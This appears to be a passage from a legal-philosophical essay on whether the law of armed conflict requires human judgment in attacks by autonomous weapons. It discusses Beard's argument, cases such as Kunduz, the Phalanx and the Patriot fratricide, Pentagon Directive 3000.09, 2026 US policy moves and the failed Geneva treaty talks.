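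Others reply that the law of war has never required a guilty person for every death. The proportionality rule allows some civilian deaths, and many breaches of the law are not crimes. Even terrible mistakes often lead to no trial. In October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed forty-two people. According to Drake, the aircraft had left without a list of protected sites, its video feed had failed and the coordinates it received led to an empty field. The crew then looked for the target by eye and chose a similar building. Military investigators concluded that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Sixteen people received administrative punishments.

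Drake uses this as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is unconvincing because people aboard the aircraft picked out the hospital. The case is better evidence that accountability often fails when people make the decisions. The investigators' reasoning is also questionable, because under the Yugoslavia tribunal's interpretation of the law, a reckless attack can be criminal even if it was unintentional.

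Kunduz weakens the case for treating autonomous weapons as uniquely unaccountable, but it does not fully answer Sparrow. He accepts that accidents happen in war and objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. The military at least disciplined sixteen people over Kunduz, whereas an investigation of the drone might find that everyone had followed the rules.

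### How far existing law can close the gap

Ford agrees with Beard about most of the obstacles but thinks existing law is sufficient for most autonomous weapons, in large part because of testing. Once testers have told a commander that a weapon cannot reliably distinguish civilian targets from military ones, the commander has the knowledge that a prosecutor needs to prove. Good testing should also prevent some civilian deaths.

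Testing helps least in assigning criminal responsibility when a weapon is good but imperfect. Suppose the drone attacked a civilian radar in 2 percent of its missions. An army that flew five hundred missions would expect about ten such attacks, and everyone in the chain of command could know this beforehand. But Ford also cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's ruling in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough for criminal responsibility. A court might therefore find no one criminally responsible for any of the ten attacks. A gap in responsibility can remain even when the weapon has been tested well, though this does not show that the law has failed, since armies already accept a similar risk with artillery.

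Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, is closer to Beard. Saxon argues that once machines act too fast for people to supervise them, the mental element of a crime may be impossible to prove. Even so, Saxon would not extend criminal law to people who are not to blame. In Saxon's view, designs in which people and machines work as a team would make it easier to hold individuals responsible, and states should also answer for the harm.

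The philosopher Miller (2025) doubts that autonomous weapons leave a gap in moral responsibility. Miller argues that leaders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, makers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Beard sees the number of people involved as an obstacle to convicting any one of them, but Miller considers it a reason to hold them jointly responsible.

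The two positions are compatible, since Beard is writing about criminal guilt and Miller allows that there may still be a legal gap. Miller would address this gap by redesigning the jobs. For example, an army could make a named officer responsible for checking that each drone had been tested in the expected weather. If the officer skipped the check, the army could discipline them without proving a war crime.

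Civil lawsuits would not fill much of the gap, at least in the United States. Human Rights Watch explains that the American military is immune from suits over wartime combat, and that its contractors have similar protection. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has therefore proposed "war torts" (a tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation), which would make states liable for serious breaches of the law of war without proof of criminal intent. This would avoid having to prove the mental element of a crime, which defeats most of the prosecutions Beard considers. But states would have to be held responsible for what their machines do. Beard doubts this will be simple, while Human Rights Watch expects it to be relatively easy. Human Rights Watch also argues that compensation without fault is no substitute for punishing someone.

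Drake lists war torts among the flawed alternatives. Drake's introduction cites Beard's earlier article on two fairly narrow points: the difference between weapons and moral persons, and what it means to call someone the "operator" of a machine that no one directly controls. Drake starts from a view much like Beard's but makes a proposal that Beard did not. Drake would weigh a weapon's military value against the loss of accountability, and would ban further work on autonomous weapons until someone can define the point at which that loss becomes too great.

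## Whether the law requires human judgment in an attack

The central claim of Beard's 2014 article is that the law of armed conflict requires a person to weigh the risk to civilians before any attack that puts them at serious risk. He argues that a state breaks the law if it uses a weapon in a way that leaves nobody able to weigh that risk, even if every officer involved is innocent of a crime.

### The argument

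The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Courts decide whether an attack respected distinction and proportionality by asking what a reasonable person in the attacker's position would have believed.
2. A machine is not such a person, however capable it is.
3. When the risk to civilians is high, a person with authority over the attack must therefore make the judgment.
4. A state that removes that person breaches its own duties.

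Courts apply this standard. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonable person could have believed that the individual under fire was a combatant. For proportionality, it asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia preferred the standard of the "reasonable military commander". It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would put the same value on a military gain and on civilian lives, and it expected even commanders to disagree in close cases, so programmers have no agreed set of values to build into a machine.

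The step from this standard to a duty is weaker. Courts also judge doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do, yet a doctor may prescribe an insulin pump that sets each dose by itself. A standard for reviewing decisions does not show that somebody must make a new one every time. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I gives Beard better support, because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. But the article does not specify how long before the shot they can decide.

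Beard separates this legal claim from the moral objection that a machine should never decide to kill a human being. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made that objection in a 2026 statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." If a robot killed only enemy soldiers in a desert with no civilians, someone who shares Gillibrand's view would object just as strongly, but the attack would raise few difficulties for Beard because there would be no harm to civilians to weigh.

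He also concedes that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that no present rule requires a human to be in charge of every targeting function. It would be hard to argue otherwise, since navies have used mines for well over a century and automatic guns for decades. He defends a duty that grows with the danger to civilians.

Beard's example is Rumsfeld's rule for strikes in Iraq expected to kill thirty or more civilians. The threshold determined who had to decide on a strike, not whether it was lawful, and it gave the most dangerous decisions to someone Congress could question about them. A machine could apply the threshold just as well, by estimating the deaths and referring the worst cases to a human.

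The example is limited evidence of a legal duty, because the rule was an American policy that Washington could have changed at any time. It also shows how little a human decision guarantees. The *New York Times* reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than fifty such strikes and that all of them were approved. Some may well have been lawful, but the figure is sobering for anyone who hopes that human judgment will mean fewer deaths.

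### One gun in three places

The Phalanx, an automatic gun on warships, shows how the duty varies. On the open sea, a captain who switches it to automatic knows almost everything the law requires. Anything approaching the ship at missile speed is probably a missile, and nobody lives below. The captain can therefore judge the civilian risk once, as close to zero, and that judgment will hold for every target the gun might engage in the next hour. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* mistakenly fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips released by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the battleship, but even this error endangered the fleet far more than civilians.

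If the ship is instead two kilometers from a busy port, the captain has to consider the ferry terminal, the local airport's flight path and where the gun may point. The gun can fire about seventy-five rounds a second, and those that miss could land in the port. The version that protects bases on land uses shells that destroy themselves in the air, largely for this reason. One decision can still cover the next few minutes, but it is out of date once a ferry comes in. The captain might reasonably block the gun from firing toward the town and leave it on manual until there is a warning of an attack.

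A similar gun on a robot that drives through a city is much harder to justify. The officer who releases it does not know whether it will meet a gunman alone on a roof or one in a stairwell with two families, or how much either gunman will matter by then. The first may be shooting at a convoy, while the second may be trying to surrender. A reasonable commander could approve one attack and refuse the other, so approving both in advance is a poor substitute for judging each one.

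In the first two places, people exercise judgment when they choose the location, hours and firing arc, so Beard can accept a Phalanx that selects its own targets and still object to the robot. The condition seems to be that the person who switches the weapon on can foresee, at least roughly, how the military gain will compare with the civilian harm for each target it may attack.

Adding a supervisor with a stop button does not necessarily help. According to the writer P. W. Singer, operators of the automatic gun that protected American bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells had about half a second to override it, and few were willing to do so. Nobody can weigh civilian lives in that time, so the operator serves only as a safety switch. That may be good enough if the gun shoots only at shells and quite inadequate if it shoots at people.

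More time does not fully solve the problem either. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operators had been trained to trust the software. The crew had the authority to decide and used it, but their decision added little to the computer's classification.

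The same thing can happen with weapons that few people would call autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, a policy paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. A pilot may release every bomb and still be approving a list of targets that nobody has examined. Beard's test handles this case better than a definition based on who releases the weapon, because he asks whether anyone weighed the target and the risk.

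### Whether the judgment can come earlier

Many military lawyers would answer that human judgment is always involved, because a commander decides to use the weapon. A court can ask whether a reasonable commander, knowing how the weapon performed in tests and who was likely to be in the area, would have released it. The reasonable-commander standard does not require the commander to make a judgment at the moment the weapon fires. Artillery officers also make their judgment before they fire, and nobody objects to the lack of further judgment while the shell is in flight.

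The American government has largely adopted this view. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* (2015) treats the rules on attacks as obligations of people rather than of weapons. In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the United States said that people could exercise judgment without manually controlling a weapon, through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

Whether a human made the required judgment depends largely on what counts as an "attack". If the robot's whole six-hour patrol is one attack, the officer who released it made that judgment, well or badly. If the robot carries out a new attack each time it opens fire, nobody judged most of the attacks. The protocol defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits either reading.

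Beard's side has a good reply in Article 51, which forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. The drafters wanted to stop air forces from treating a whole district as one target and flattening it. An officer who approves "any gunman in the eastern district until noon" is doing something similar. The comparison is imperfect because the robot may fire far more accurately than a bomber, but the officer has still replaced separate judgments with a general one in a place where separate judgments matter.

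The objection therefore succeeds for the ship and mostly fails for the city. It also means that Beard's thesis needs restating. The law requires a human judgment specific enough to determine whether the attack is proportionate, but it does not seem to require that judgment at the instant of attack. In a crowded and changing place, the judgment usually has to be made close to the time of the attack to be specific enough.

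### State responsibility without a guilty person

Beard claims that the search for a guilty individual "foreshadows" trouble in holding states responsible. A more direct objection to this claim is that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do without proof of anyone's guilt, and members of those forces still deploy the weapons. The UN's International Law Commission included no general requirement of intent or negligence in its 2001 articles, the standard statement of these rules.

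This objection is right about attribution, but Beard's worry still applies to breach, which responsibility also requires. The rules on attacks define a breach partly by what the attacker expected or should have found out. Suppose the army had tested the radar-hunting drone in all weathers and reasonably accepted its 2 percent error rate, and that on the day of the attack nobody expected harm to the airport or skipped a feasible check. The drone's conduct is attributable to the state, but it is unclear which rule the state has broken. The difficulty in criminal law therefore extends to state responsibility where the obligation itself depends on someone's state of mind or care.

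States sometimes compensate victims anyway. After the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, the United States eventually agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Crootof's proposal for "war torts" would require states to make such payments.

Beard's own theory offers another solution to the problem he raises about state responsibility. If the law requires a person to judge dangerous attacks, then a state breaches it just by deciding to send a robot into a city with nobody able to judge. Lawyers would not have to ask what the machine "expected". This is probably the best reason to accept the human-judgment requirement, but it also means that the problem of state responsibility shrinks to the extent that Beard's central argument succeeds.

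### The critics

In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict* (*International Law Studies*, 2020), Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor and former Army lawyer, argued that the law does not require human judgment in an attack. He looked at what states had said about autonomous weapons and found no consensus that a human must select and engage targets. He argued that states should not create such a rule now, because machines might eventually follow the law better than people do.

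Jensen's survey challenges Beard's argument less than its title suggests. Beard already accepts that no rule requires a human for every targeting function. They disagree about the dangerous cases, where states' silence can support either side. Jensen takes that silence to mean that states are free to act, whereas Beard thinks the existing rules on distinction and proportionality already assume that a human makes the judgment.

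In *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller argued that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm. Decades of psychological research show that fear, anger, fatigue and bias impair human perception and reasoning. On the *Vincennes*, for example, the ship's computer system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending toward them.

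This argument is strong against people who oppose autonomous weapons on the grounds that humans are more careful or merciful, but weaker against a claim about what the law currently requires. A legal system may require a human judge even if a computer would make fewer errors, as criminal courts do. Still, if machines turned out to kill far fewer civilians in cities, governments would have good reason to change the rule, and Beard's argument gives them no reason to keep it.

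The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of war, is closer to Beard's view. It holds that people must comply with the rules on attacks and cannot hand that duty to a machine. But since 2021 it has also asked states for a new treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The treaty would be less urgent if existing law clearly imposed these limits.

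### Directive 3000.09

Beard thought state practice could produce a customary ban if states consistently refused to field weapons beyond effective human judgment and came to regard this as a legal duty. But he thought states might instead add autonomy gradually, without anyone objecting, until the practice itself counted as evidence that the law allowed it.

The most detailed practice Beard could draw on was American. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of November 2012 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its categories of weapons closely match the three places above. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx, can go through the ordinary approval process as long as they do not select people as targets. A mobile robot that hunts people would need approval from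 senior officials before development and again before fielding.

The word "appropriate" leaves much open, and the officials can approve the weapons they review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, kept the phrase about human judgment. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized it for still allowing waivers of some senior reviews and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

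Such a directive is useful evidence of how a government behaves, but it does little to establish customary law because the Pentagon presented it as policy, not as a legal duty. The department can therefore withdraw the requirement without admitting a change in its view of the law.

That possibility became real on June 5, 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon ninety days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. One aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. The directive's terms were still in dispute in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The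 Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

Other American practice that year also pointed toward more autonomy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the department took coercive action against the company. Beard's question matters more under a term like this, because the law is the only limit left. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes it as meant to combine and improve military drone operations. Many drones still have human operators,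 so we can't infer much from the new command alone about who will choose targets.

The defense bill before Congress in June moved somewhat in the opposite direction. It would have put some of the directive's testing rules into law and required the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill also referred to human judgment but, as NOTUS pointed out, did not explain what that judgment would look like, so such a clause could become law without changing the half-second veto.

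### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, the year of Beard's article. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. The wording is close to Beard's, but the principles are not binding, and governments that accept them can still disagree about when the human has to decide.

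At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed for negotiators to finish a binding treaty within a year. More than a hundred states wanted a new law, but the attempt failed on November 21 after negotiators could not overcome Russian objections in an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the *Guardian*, says the conference produced a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) likewise reports that the 128 member states could not agree to negotiate a binding ban.

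The size of the majority does not show that a customary ban is forming. The states that wanted a treaty argued that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges, which suggests that many of them think the present law is incomplete. Customary law also gives particular weight to states that build and use the weapons, including Russia and the United States. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny described both as trying to block binding rules.

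But a hundred governments have publicly objected to the spread of autonomous weapons, which makes it difficult for any state to claim later that the rest of the world silently accepted them. Neither of Beard's two outcomes has happened yet, though armies are moving faster than diplomats. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Because the convention works by consensus, a single state will still be able to block a treaty then.
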